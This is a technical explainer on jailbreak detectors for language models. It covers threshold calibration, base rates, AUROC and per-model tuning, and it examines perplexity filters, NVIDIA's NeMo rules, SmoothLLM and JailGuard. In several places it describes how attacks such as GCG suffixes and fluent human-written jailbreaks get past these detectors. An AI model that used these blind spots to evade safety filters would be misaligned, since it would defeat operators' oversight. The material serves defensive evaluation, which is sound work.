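# How threshold calibration and model-specific tuning limit jailbreak detectors across language models

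## What a jailbreak detector does and where its threshold comes from

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, to refuse certain requests, such as requests for instructions to build a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse. A jailbreak detector is a program that runs alongside a model, called its target model, and flags prompts or responses that appear to be part of a jailbreak. The operator can then block the exchange and return a stock refusal.

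Nearly every jailbreak detector computes a score and compares it with a threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold, and usually also train or configure whatever produces the score, using particular models and collections of prompts. A detector that performs well on those can perform much worse on others. This problem dates from the first filters of 2023 and still appeared in evaluations from November 2026.

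### Where a detector looks

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than forty such systems, sorts them by when they act. Some read only the prompt, before the target model processes it. The simplest of these compute perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, which is high for the gibberish that some automated attacks append. Others run a classifier trained on labelled prompts, or ask a second language model what the user is trying to get. None of these methods requires access to the target model, and a blocked prompt uses none of its computing time. But they can miss a harmful request that looks harmless on its surface.

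Other detectors read signals from inside the target model as it processes the prompt, such as hidden states (the lists of numbers each layer of the model passes to the next) or gradients (how the model's output would change with small changes to its weights). These detectors need access to the model's internals, so they can be used on open-weight models or by companies guarding their own systems, but not on models available only through a remote interface.

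Detectors that read the target model's answer can only run after the model has produced it. Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe, reads the prompt and the answer together. SmoothLLM sends several altered copies of the prompt to the target model and takes a vote over the answers, which adds further delay.

Whether a detector reads prompts, hidden states or responses affects how well it transfers to other models. A prompt is the same text whichever model receives it. Hidden states mean little outside the model that produced them, since another model has its own layers and coordinates. Responses fall between the two because they are ordinary text, but models word refusals differently.

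### From score to decision

A detector score is the number that a detector assigns to a prompt or response, where higher means more suspicious. The threshold is the score above which the detector flags the input. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, keep the two apart in their notation. They write the score as $s(x;R)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $R$ stands for any reference data that the detector uses in scoring. The threshold depends on a set $C$ of benign prompts and on a false-positive budget $a$, the share of benign prompts that the operator is willing to flag by mistake:

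$$\tau = Q_{1-a}\left(\{s(x;R) : x \in C\}\right)$$

Here $Q_{1-a}$ is the $(1-a)$ quantile, the smallest score such that at least a share $1-a$ of the calibration prompts score at or below it. The detector flags $x$ when $s(x;R) > \tau$. Choosing $\tau$ from sample data in this way is called threshold calibration.

Suppose ten benign prompts receive these scores:

0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.19, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.46, 0.72

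A budget of 10% calls for the 0.9 quantile. Nine of the ten scores are at or below 0.46, so the threshold is 0.46 and the detector flags only the prompt at 0.72, which is the intended one in ten. With a budget of 20%, the threshold drops to 0.31 and the detector flags two prompts. With a budget of 5%, ten prompts are too few to locate the top 5% of scores. The nine lowest scores make up only 90% of the ten, so the threshold has to be the highest score, 0.72, and the detector flags no prompts.

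Real calibration sets are larger, but a strict budget uses up the extra prompts quickly. With 1,000 benign prompts and a budget of 1%, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, as Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, point out, so a handful of unusual prompts decide where it lands. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a worst-case guarantee. With $m$ independent calibration prompts, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the false-positive rate on further prompts from the same source is at most

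$$a + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is about 9.6 percentage points with 200 prompts and 4.3 points with 1,000. Reducing it to one point takes about 18,000 prompts. The bound is loose because it holds for any distribution of scores. For 200 prompts and a 5% budget, Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance would ordinarily raise the realised rate to no more than about 9%. Both calculations assume that later traffic comes from the same source as the calibration prompts. If it does not, adding more prompts from the original source will not fix the threshold.

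The quantile rule uses only benign prompts. This is convenient because they are more plentiful than new attacks, but it means there is no guarantee of how many attacks the detector will catch.

Thresholds are also set in other ways. Many classifiers output a number between 0 and 1 and flag anything above 0.5, a conventional cut-off that isn't chosen to give a particular rate of false alarms. NVIDIA's *jailbreak protection* documentation describes a default perplexity threshold based on attacks. The threshold, 1845.65, is the second-lowest value among 50 prompts from one automated attack method, and it catches 49 of them. Researchers sometimes pick the threshold on the same benign prompts that they then test on. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), an evaluation of detectors for prompt injection (instructions planted in material that a model processes), does this and acknowledges that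 it favours the detectors, because an operator would have to pick the threshold in advance.

### Measuring the decisions

Once a threshold is set, every input falls into one of four groups: attacks the detector flags (true positives, TP), attacks it misses (false negatives, FN), benign inputs it flags (false positives, FP) and benign inputs it lets through (true negatives, TN). The usual measures are ratios of the counts in these groups.

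- The true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is TP / (TP + FN), the share of attacks that the detector flags.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign inputs that it flags.
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that point to a real attack.
- Accuracy is (TP + TN) divided by the number of inputs, the share of all decisions that are correct.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, which works out as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

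A detector's operating point is its TPR and FPR at a given threshold. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it, and raising the threshold has the opposite effect.

A detector's TPR is not the share of harm it prevents, because it can include attacks that would have failed anyway. Tehabsim and colleagues, for example, count every attack prompt, whether or not the target model would have complied with it. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared successful and failed attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They disguised 100 harmful requests as jailbreaks, of which 27 worked. A filter with a nominal FPR of 5% blocked 42.5% of the attacks that failed but only 14.8% of those that succeeded, for an overall TPR of about 35%. These percentages are rough because few attacks succeeded and an automated judge identified them.

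### When attacks are rare

Unlike TPR and FPR, precision, accuracy and F1 depend on how common attacks are. Test sets often contain a far higher share of attacks than an operator would expect in ordinary traffic. For example, *JBShield* (2025) presents a detector that reads hidden states and evaluates it on equal numbers of benign and jailbreak prompts.

Consider instead 1,000,000 prompts of which 1,000 are jailbreaks.

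| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% TPR, 5% FPR | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% | 0.03 | 95.0% |
| 90% TPR, 1% FPR | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 0.15 | 99.0% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 99.9% |

At an FPR of 5%, the detector wrongly flags 49,950 of the 999,000 benign prompts. A reviewer would have to read about 56 flagged prompts for each jailbreak found, or about 12 at an FPR of 1%. The detector that flags nothing has the highest accuracy of the three. On a test set split evenly between attacks and benign prompts, the detector with 90% TPR and 5% FPR would have a precision of 94.7% and an F1 of 0.92 at the same threshold.

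Axelsson (1999) made this argument about intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and he expected that nobody would respond to them. He concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system.

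The same arithmetic applies to measured detectors. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with 7.6% precision when attacks make up 2% of cases, and calculates that precision would fall to 0.4% if attacks made up 0.1%. Precision also depends on the benign cases. At the 2% rate, it is 11.7% when they are all ordinary and 3.9% when they are all deliberately difficult.

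How much precision an operator needs depends on the consequences of a flag. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), on defences against scams and impersonation, notes that more false alarms may be justified when a flag triggers a call-back before a large money transfer than when it blocks a routine call. It also calculates that with one attack per thousand interactions and 90% of attacks caught, an FPR of 0.1% gives a precision of 47.4%, meaning just under half of flags are real attacks. Careful evaluations therefore report the TPR at a fixed low FPR, commonly 1% or 5%.

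### Ranking and operating point

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold varies. The AUROC equals the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input, counting ties as half, and can be computed by comparing every attack with every benign input. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

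The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a change that preserves the order doesn't affect it. Such a change can still affect the FPR at a fixed threshold. Suppose five benign prompts score 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and five jailbreaks score 7, 9, 10, 11 and 12. With an FPR budget of 20%, the threshold is 6. Only one of the 25 pairs is in the wrong order, the jailbreak at 7 and the benign prompt at 8, so the AUROC is 24/25, or 0.96. Now suppose the target model changes and every score moves by 2, while the threshold stays at 6.

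| Scores | Benign | Jailbreak | FPR | TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 7, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 20% | 100% | 0.96 |
| All up by 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 9, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 60% | 100% | 0.96 |
| All down by 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0% | 80% | 0.96 |

An upward shift triples the false alarms, while a downward shift removes them but causes the detector to start missing attacks. An operator who checked only the AUROC would see no change in either case. In one case that Shire and Kim measured, a model update raised the FPR at a frozen threshold from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC moved by less than 0.006.

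A detector with a high AUROC can still detect jailbreaks poorly, even when nothing has shifted. If every jailbreak scored between 0.31 and 0.46, each would outrank eight of the ten benign prompts from the earlier example, and the AUROC would be 0.80. The detector would catch none of the jailbreaks with a 10% budget, which sets the threshold at 0.46, and all of them with a 20% budget, which sets it at 0.31. Tehabsim and colleagues found a similar pattern for one detector and one attack family (a group of jailbreaks made by the same method). The AUROC was 0.942, but the TPR rose from 11.4% at an FPR of 5.4% to 100% at an FPR of 7.6%.

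They distinguish such operating-point failures from ranking failures, in which attacks do not score higher than benign prompts. A new threshold can fix only operating-point failures, perhaps with more false alarms.

### Threshold calibration and probability calibration

"Calibration" can also refer to probability calibration, which makes a classifier's stated confidence match how often it is right. Of the prompts it scores at 0.8, about 80% should be jailbreaks. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, note that neural networks tend to be overconfident and that temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by one fitted constant, can correct much of this. They argue that a detector needs well-calibrated probabilities to work under a strict limit on false positives.

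Calibration matters to an operator who picks a cut-off such as 0.9 and takes the number at face value. The quantile rule doesn't require calibrated scores because it works on any score that ranks inputs, including perplexity, which is not a probability of attack. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so an operator who recomputes the quantile afterwards will flag exactly the same prompts as before.

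Probability calibration can also fail on new data. Luo and colleagues rescaled a detector's scores on one dataset, which cut the average gap between confidence and actual frequency from 0.045 to 0.009. On English prompts that had been translated into another language and back, the same rescaling widened the gap from 0.041 to 0.171, although the AUROC on those prompts was 0.987. They test ranking, probability calibration and threshold transfer separately because each can fail while the others work.

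### What someone has to fit

Model-specific tuning means fitting any part of a detector, most visibly its threshold, to one language model. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of scores on about 100 safe items for each of three models that accept images as well as text. This gives thresholds of 0.253 for LLaVA, 0.335 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.207 for CogVLM. An operator could use the same rule to set a threshold for a fourth model, but would have no reason to reuse any of these values.

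A trained classifier has other fitted parts besides its threshold. Shire and Kim study probes, which are small linear classifiers that read a model's hidden states. To build one, they choose a layer, compute each feature's mean and spread to put all features on a common scale, fit the classifier's weights on 3,200 labelled prompts, and then set a threshold. All four steps use a single version of the target model. The probe cannot run on the next version if its hidden states have a different length, so Shire and Kim had to leave out one pair of models.

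Some detectors compare each new prompt with stored reference examples. *JBShield* uses 30 benign, 30 harmful and 30 jailbreak prompts to identify how each type of attack appears inside the model. For two of the attacks, a larger sample led to overfitting. Replacing the reference examples ($R$ in the notation of Tehabsim and colleagues) changes the scores and therefore the threshold, while replacing the calibration prompts ($C$) changes only the threshold.

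Detectors that read responses may rely on a list of refusal phrases. *NegBLEURT Forest* (Sleem, Francois and colleagues, 2025) presents a method intended to avoid threshold calibration, but the method still compares responses with about 50 common refusals, which could be a poor match for a model that declines in other words.

Running the same detector with different amounts of tuning can show how much each fitted part contributes. *SALLIE* (2026), which also studies a detector that reads hidden states, compares three versions: one with settings shared across models, one that resets only the threshold for each model, and one that refits the whole configuration for each model. If an evaluation reports only a fully tuned detector, readers cannot tell how much of its accuracy would carry over to a new model or dataset, or which fitted parts would need refitting.

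## Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter has only two fitted parts, the language model that computes the score and the threshold. Two groups tested such filters against the same attack in 2023 and chose both parts differently. NVIDIA still documents a version with default thresholds, each derived from one sample of attacks.

### What perplexity measures

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a prompt $x$ of $t$ tokens, perplexity is

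$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability of token $i$ given the earlier ones. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If a model gives three tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. If the last probability is 1/8,000 instead, the perplexity rises to 40.

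Both 2023 papers used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack from Zou and colleagues that automatically generates a suffix and appends it to a harmful request. GCG picks tokens for their effect on the target model, and its standard form has no term that favours readable text. The suffix therefore usually looks like gibberish, and a language model gives most of its tokens very low probabilities. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated 1,407 prompts with GCG and scored them with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. By comparison, Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* reports a perplexity of 16.44 for the large version of GPT-2 on a standard collection of Wikipedia articles.

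That figure also depends on how the program handles long text. GPT-2 can process only 1,024 tokens at once. If the program cuts the articles into separate blocks of that size, the perplexity is 19.44. Overlapping the blocks lowers it to 16.44, because fewer tokens are scored with little context before them.

### One rule applied to five models

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested perplexity filters on five open chat models with six to seven billion parameters each. Each model computed the perplexity of the prompts it received. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English. None of these requests triggers the filter by itself, so the filter is meant to detect only the adversarial suffixes added to them.

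They also tried a windowed version, which splits the prompt into chunks of ten tokens and flags the prompt if any chunk's perplexity exceeds the highest of any chunk in AdvBench. A short run of gibberish raises the perplexity of a single chunk more than it raises the average over the whole prompt.

Both versions caught almost every GCG prompt. The plain filter let through about 1% of them on ChatGLM and none on the other models, and the windowed filter let through none at all. Jain and colleagues then ran the filters on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. Their pass rates imply these false-positive rates:

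| Model | Plain filter | Windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

The rule does not limit the false-positive rate (FPR), because it sets the threshold without using benign prompts. The FPR is the share of ordinary instructions with higher perplexity than the highest-perplexity AdvBench prompt. The threshold also depends on that single prompt, so if AdvBench had included one with higher perplexity, the threshold would have been higher and the filter would have blocked fewer benign prompts.

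The plain filter blocked four times as many benign prompts on Vicuna as on Falcon, although the rule and the prompts were the same. Models split text into tokens differently, which directly affects perplexity, as Hugging Face notes. Their training data also differs, so a model trained on a lot of code usually gives code a lower perplexity.

The models must rank prompts differently by perplexity for this gap to arise. If Vicuna's perplexity for every text were exactly twice Falcon's, its threshold would also double and both filters would block the same prompts. But suppose the highest-scoring AdvBench prompt has a perplexity of 200 under two models, and a benign question containing some code scores 150 under one and 400 under the other. Only the second model's filter would block the question. Recomputing the threshold for each model, as Jain and colleagues did, corrects for differences in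 the overall level of the scores but not for differences in ranking.

### One scoring model for every target

Alon and Kamfonas avoided this problem by using GPT-2 to score every prompt, regardless of which model it was meant for. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) replaces the neural network with counts of short word sequences in a large body of text, on the grounds that perplexities from different language models are not comparable. Its threshold lets through 99.9% of real text, equivalent to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, although the paper's aim is to compare attacks on equal terms.

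A shared scoring model gives each prompt the same score for every target, but someone still has to choose the threshold from data. Alon and Kamfonas pooled their GCG prompts with 79 jailbreaks written by people and about 175,000 benign prompts from seven sources. They chose the threshold that gave the highest F2, a relative of F1 that puts more weight on catching attacks:

$$F_2 = \frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP + 4\,FN + FP}$$

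In the F2 score, one missed attack counts as much as four false alarms. The best single threshold was 997. A threshold of 400 had a lower F2, which must come from extra false alarms, since lowering the threshold can't reduce the number of attacks caught.

The best threshold depends on the mix of prompts. Attacks made up less than 1% of the pool, and two thirds of the benign prompts came from a single instruction dataset. An operator whose users mostly paste in code would probably need a different threshold, even with the same scoring model and attacks. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledge that more data from real interactions would be ideal.

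Some of the benign prompts had perplexities ten times higher than those of the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases from the middle of a conversation, especially ones with code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols or words from other languages. A few one-word prompts, such as "Continue" and "thanks", had no defined perplexity because there was no earlier text from which to predict them.

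GCG prompts are longer because each contains a full request as well as a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier built from many small decision trees on perplexity and length in tokens. It did better than either single threshold on the test set.

| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2, without human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
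| Classifier on perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set. These counts and the F2 scores imply about one false alarm among some 26,000 benign test prompts. But the classifier caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, which are fluent English and have perplexities similar to those of ordinary prompts.

The overall F2 of 94.2% barely reflects this failure because the test set had almost 16 machine-made attacks for every human-written one. With equal numbers of each and the same detection rates, the F2 would have been about 55%.

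Researchers still use perplexity as a baseline when they test newer detectors, though it remains weak against fluent attacks. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) ran 100 fluent jailbreaks, mostly from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub, on six open-weight models. A perplexity detector flagged none of them on any model at any of five thresholds (3,000 records in total). Recalibration can't fix this, because the jailbreaks scored at or below the range of benign prompts, and any threshold low enough to catch them would also flag most benign traffic. Pratap and colleagues attribute the failure to how people deploy the filter rather than to its design, since Alon and Kamfonas had said in 2023 that their method did not work on human-written jailbreaks.

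### Why length and perplexity are linked

Among GCG prompts, perplexity falls as length increases, and the points lie close to a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a blog post that reproduces part of Alon and Kamfonas's analysis, argues that this pattern comes from how perplexity averages over tokens.

Each attack consists of a request $r$, which has low perplexity, and a suffix $s$, which has very high perplexity. If the request has little effect on how predictable the suffix is, the logarithm of the overall perplexity is an average of the two parts, weighted by their lengths $t_r$ and $t_s$:

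$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(r+s) \approx \frac{t_r \log \mathrm{PPL}(r) + t_s \log \mathrm{PPL}(s)}{t_r + t_s}$$

The post tests this with a simulation. Requests average 14.5 tokens with a perplexity of about 10, and suffixes average 28 tokens with a perplexity of about 25,000. The simulated prompts almost exactly overlap the real ones. The match shows that averaging alone can produce the pattern, but it doesn't prove that the two parts are independent, which the post calls a big assumption.

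With the simulation's average values, a 10-token request plus a suffix has a perplexity of about 3,190, while a 20-token request plus the same suffix has a perplexity of about 960. A threshold of 1,000 would flag the first prompt and pass the second, even though both contain the same suffix. The best threshold therefore depends partly on how long the requests in the sample are.

This also helps explain why adding length as a second feature worked so well. A classifier that uses length can account for the lower perplexity of longer attacks. However, Alon and Kamfonas trained theirs on one attack method with its default settings, and suffixes of a different length or strangeness would change the relationship between length and perplexity. Jain and colleagues' windowed filter addresses the averaging more directly by scoring each chunk separately.

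The post proposes scoring single tokens instead. A token's surprisal is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. Entropy is the average surprisal at that point in the text, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. The score is surprisal minus entropy, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. A person's name, for example, is hard to predict, but entropy is usually high there too, so the score can stay small. Ordinary text scores around 0, and suffix tokens often score between 0.5 and 1. The post uses GPT-2 for these measurements and leaves tests on other models to future work, so it is unclear whether one threshold would suit several models.

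### NVIDIA's default thresholds

NeMo Guardrails is an open-source library from NVIDIA for adding safety checks to applications built on language models. Its two perplexity rules both use the large version of GPT-2, whatever the target model is. NVIDIA documents a default threshold for each rule, but operators can set their own.

The first rule divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result is above 89.79. It flags long, fluent text, which is nearly the reverse of what the 2023 filters do. It can therefore catch a long human-written jailbreak, but it can also flag any long, well-written document. NVIDIA calculated the following values from a mixture of public datasets.

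| Length divided by perplexity | Jailbreaks | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 12.90 | 0.46 |
| Median | 47.32 | 2.40 |
| 75th percentile | 116.94 | 18.78 |
| Mean | 89.79 | 27.11 |
| Maximum | 1,380.55 | 3,418.62 |

The default threshold is the jailbreaks' mean perplexity, which doesn't correspond to any particular detection rate. In this sample, some very high values pull the mean well above the median, so the filter catches only 31.19% of the jailbreaks, with a false positive rate of 7.44%. If one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, the filter would flag about 240 prompts for each jailbreak it caught.

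Lowering the threshold would not help much. At 12.90, the rule would catch three quarters of the jailbreaks but also flag more than a quarter of the other prompts. Raising the threshold enough to remove every false alarm would also remove every detection, because the highest-scoring prompt in the sample is not a jailbreak.

NVIDIA inspected the false positives and found some mislabelled examples and many prompts that resembled system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. It considers the rule generally safe for simple question answering. The false-positive rate could be much higher than 7.44% in an application that passes long instructions through the filter.

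The second rule applies only to prompts of more than 20 words. It computes perplexity separately for the beginning and the end of a prompt, and flags the prompt if either value is above 1845.65. This is the threshold described earlier, which catches 49 of 50 GCG prompts. NVIDIA reports an FPR of 0.04% on the same benign prompts.

The 0.04% is a measurement, but the 49 out of 50 follows from how NVIDIA chose the threshold. A threshold set at the second-lowest of 50 scores will catch about 49 of them, whatever the scores are. It would miss about 4% (2/51) of new prompts from the same source on average. That estimate covers only GCG-style attacks scored in the same way. Alon and Kamfonas computed perplexity over the whole prompt, and more than one in ten of their generated prompts scored below 1,000, so a threshold of 1845.65 would miss those.

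NVIDIA warns that both rules are intended only for English and will give significantly more false positives on code and on text in other languages. The published FPRs are therefore a poor guide for a coding assistant or a multilingual service. GPT-2 was trained mostly on English web pages, and because it is used for every target model, this limitation applies to all of them. An operator could use the quantile rule to choose a new threshold from its own benign traffic. But if that traffic mixes English questions with code, a threshold high enough to let the code through might miss some of the attacks.

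### Checking flagged prompts instead of blocking them

Jain and colleagues found that their filters dropped roughly one in ten benign prompts, a rate they considered untenable. They argued that a perplexity filter could still be valuable for selecting prompts for other defences, or as one of several signals for identifying malicious users. A false alarm would then lead to some extra processing instead of a refusal.

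One defence they suggested for flagged prompts is paraphrasing, in which a second model rewrites the prompt before it reaches the target model. This usually removes the adversarial suffix. In their tests, paraphrasing reduced the success rate of GCG attacks on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for harmful requests with no suffix. On Guanaco, the rate fell from 96% to 33%, compared with 31% for requests with no suffix.

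Paraphrasing every prompt also worsened answers to benign instructions, by about 10% on Vicuna and 15% on Guanaco in the AlpacaEval benchmark. If only flagged prompts were paraphrased, most benign prompts would avoid this loss, and those flagged by mistake would still get an answer. Jain and colleagues called this combination of filtering and paraphrasing the most realistic use of paraphrasing, but the figures above come from tests of paraphrasing alone.

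The filter adds delay to every prompt. NVIDIA ran its perplexity rules in a separate container and measured an average delay of 115 milliseconds on a GPU and about two seconds on a CPU.

Sending flagged prompts to a second check makes false alarms less harmful, so an operator can set a lower threshold and catch more machine-made suffixes. This helps much less with fluent jailbreaks such as those Pratap and colleagues collected. Those prompts score no higher than ordinary ones, so the filter would have to send most benign traffic to the second check to include them.

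## Comparing responses to avoid setting a threshold

Since perplexity filters miss fluent jailbreaks, some detectors examine the target model's responses instead, often after small random changes to the prompt. Many jailbreaks depend on exact wording, so changing a few characters can turn a harmful answer into a refusal, while an ordinary question with a few typos usually gets much the same answer.

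SmoothLLM and JailGuard (both 2023) use this difference, but each requires someone to choose a cut-off. Sleem and colleagues designed NegBLEURT Forest (2025) to work without one.

### SmoothLLM's vote

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) showed that GCG suffixes are fragile. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% of the time on Llama-2. Changing 10% of the characters in each suffix could reduce the success rate to below 1%.

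SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of a prompt, randomly changes $q$ percent of the characters in each copy, and sends every copy to the target model. A function $\mathrm{JB}$ then gives each response $R_j$ a 1 if it is a jailbreak and a 0 if it isn't. The copies vote for "jailbreak" if

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathrm{JB}(R_j) > \gamma$$

and SmoothLLM returns a random response that agrees with the vote. With ten copies and $\gamma = 1/2$, at least six responses must be jailbreaks before the user receives one.

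The margin $\gamma$ is a threshold. By default, Robey and colleagues set it to 1/2, a simple majority, without fitting it to data. They also try $(N-1)/N$, at which a single harmless response decides the vote. The two margins gave similar protection on two attacks and four models, but they may not elsewhere. Suppose an operator uses ten copies and blocks any prompt that does not pass the vote, and the model has a 20% chance of refusing each copy of some attack. If the copies are independent, a majority vote would block the attack 3% of the time and the stricter vote 89% of the time. But if the model has a 2% chance of refusing each copy of a benign prompt, the stricter vote would also block 18% of benign prompts, while a majority vote would block almost none.

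The best values of $N$ and $q$ depend on the attack. For their main results, Robey and colleagues tried a range of values for both and reported the combination that worked best. An operator could not do this before an attack arrived. With $N$ fixed at ten copies and $q$ at 5% of characters, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 58% to 1% on a standard set of harmful requests. The success rate of PAIR, an attack that uses a language model to write readable jailbreaks, fell only from 82% to 47%.

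The paper also derives the probability that SmoothLLM stops an attack, assuming that the attack fails exactly when at least $k$ characters of its suffix change. The GCG prompts for Llama-2 averaged 168 characters, about 96 of them in the suffix. Suppose $k$ is 8. At $q = 5\%$, SmoothLLM changes eight characters in each copy of the prompt, and the chance that all eight are in the suffix is about 1% per copy. At $q = 10\%$, it changes 16 characters, and the chance that at least eight are in the suffix is about 80%. However, $k$ depends on the attack and the model it targets, and the operator doesn't know its value. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes the assumption by letting a small share of heavily altered prompts still succeed, but that share is a second unknown.

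Raising $q$ also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. On a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, SmoothLLM with 20 copies and 5% of characters altered cut Llama-2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%, even with the type of alteration that lowered accuracy the least.

### The list of refusal phrases

SmoothLLM also needs a way to recognise a jailbreak. For GCG, Robey and colleagues followed earlier work and searched each response for refusal phrases. Their list for open-weight models has 13 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and a separate list for closed models has about 50, including "OpenAI", "creativity" and "awesome coffee". A response that contains none of the phrases counts as a jailbreak. For other attacks, they used Llama Guard or GPT-4 to judge responses.

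The phrase rule also labels a normal answer to a normal question as a "jailbreak". This does no harm in SmoothLLM itself, which then returns a normal answer. Researchers who use SmoothLLM as a detector instead treat a majority of refusals as the sign of an attack.

The phrase lists work only if the target model refuses in the expected words. When $q$ was high, models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols. Such a reply is harmless, but the phrase check can count it as a jailbreak. Robey and colleagues found that this sometimes made attacks appear more successful under heavier alteration.

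Later measurements suggest that such errors are common. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares two automated judges with the majority view of three human experts. A phrase-based judge agreed with the experts on 62.0% of responses and wrongly labelled 53.2% of the harmless ones as jailbreaks. GPT-4 agreed with them on 92.0% and mislabelled 4.8% of the harmless ones. Phrase lists remain in use because they are fast and free. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applies a list of 30 phrases to about 215,000 responses, but acknowledges that this method can misclassify unusual refusals and answers that comply despite including a refusal phrase.

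### JailGuard's divergence threshold

*JailGuard* (2023) describes a detector that measures how much a model's responses to variants of the same prompt differ. The detector makes eight variants by adding punctuation, inserting a mask symbol, or translating the prompt into another language and back. It sends them to the target model and represents each response by the average of its word vectors, which are lists of numbers that encode word meanings.

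The detector then computes the cosine similarity $S_{ij}$ between every pair of responses. For each response $i$, it rescales the similarities so that they add up to 1:

$$Q_i(k) = \frac{S_{ik}}{\sum_{l} S_{il}}$$

It compares these profiles using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

$$D_{ij} = \sum_{k} Q_i(k)\log\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}$$

JailGuard flags the prompt if any $D_{ij}$ reaches a threshold $\theta$, which is 0.02 for text and 0.025 for images.

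Suppose seven of the eight responses have a similarity of 0.95 to one another, and the eighth is a refusal with a similarity of 0.60 to each of them. The largest divergence is then about 0.060, so JailGuard flags the prompt. If the refusal's similarity to the others were 0.80, the largest divergence would be about 0.010, and the prompt would pass. A model that refuses at length and repeats much of the question could produce the higher similarity, so the right threshold depends on how the target model words its refusals.

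If the model refuses every variant, the responses are nearly identical and the divergence is low. JailGuard therefore has a second rule that flags a prompt whenever all the responses contain a refusal phrase.

JailGuard chose both thresholds, and how often to apply each kind of alteration, by comparing results on a random 70% of its data. It then reported results on the whole dataset. This overlap probably inflates the results only slightly, because there were only a few settings to fit and about 7,000 text prompts to fit them on. A larger limitation is that the remaining 30% contains the same attack families and comes from the same target model, GPT-3.5 for text and MiniGPT-4 for images. The results therefore cannot show whether a threshold of 0.02 would suit a different model.

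JailGuard detected 86.1% of 4,000 text attacks and wrongly flagged 13.8% of 6,000 benign prompts. Half of the attacks were prompt injections, which often produce an answer with no refusal phrase. The best version of SmoothLLM detected only 45.0% of the attacks, but its precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 6% of the benign prompts, less than half of JailGuard's rate. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, JailGuard would raise about 160 false alarms for each attack it caught.

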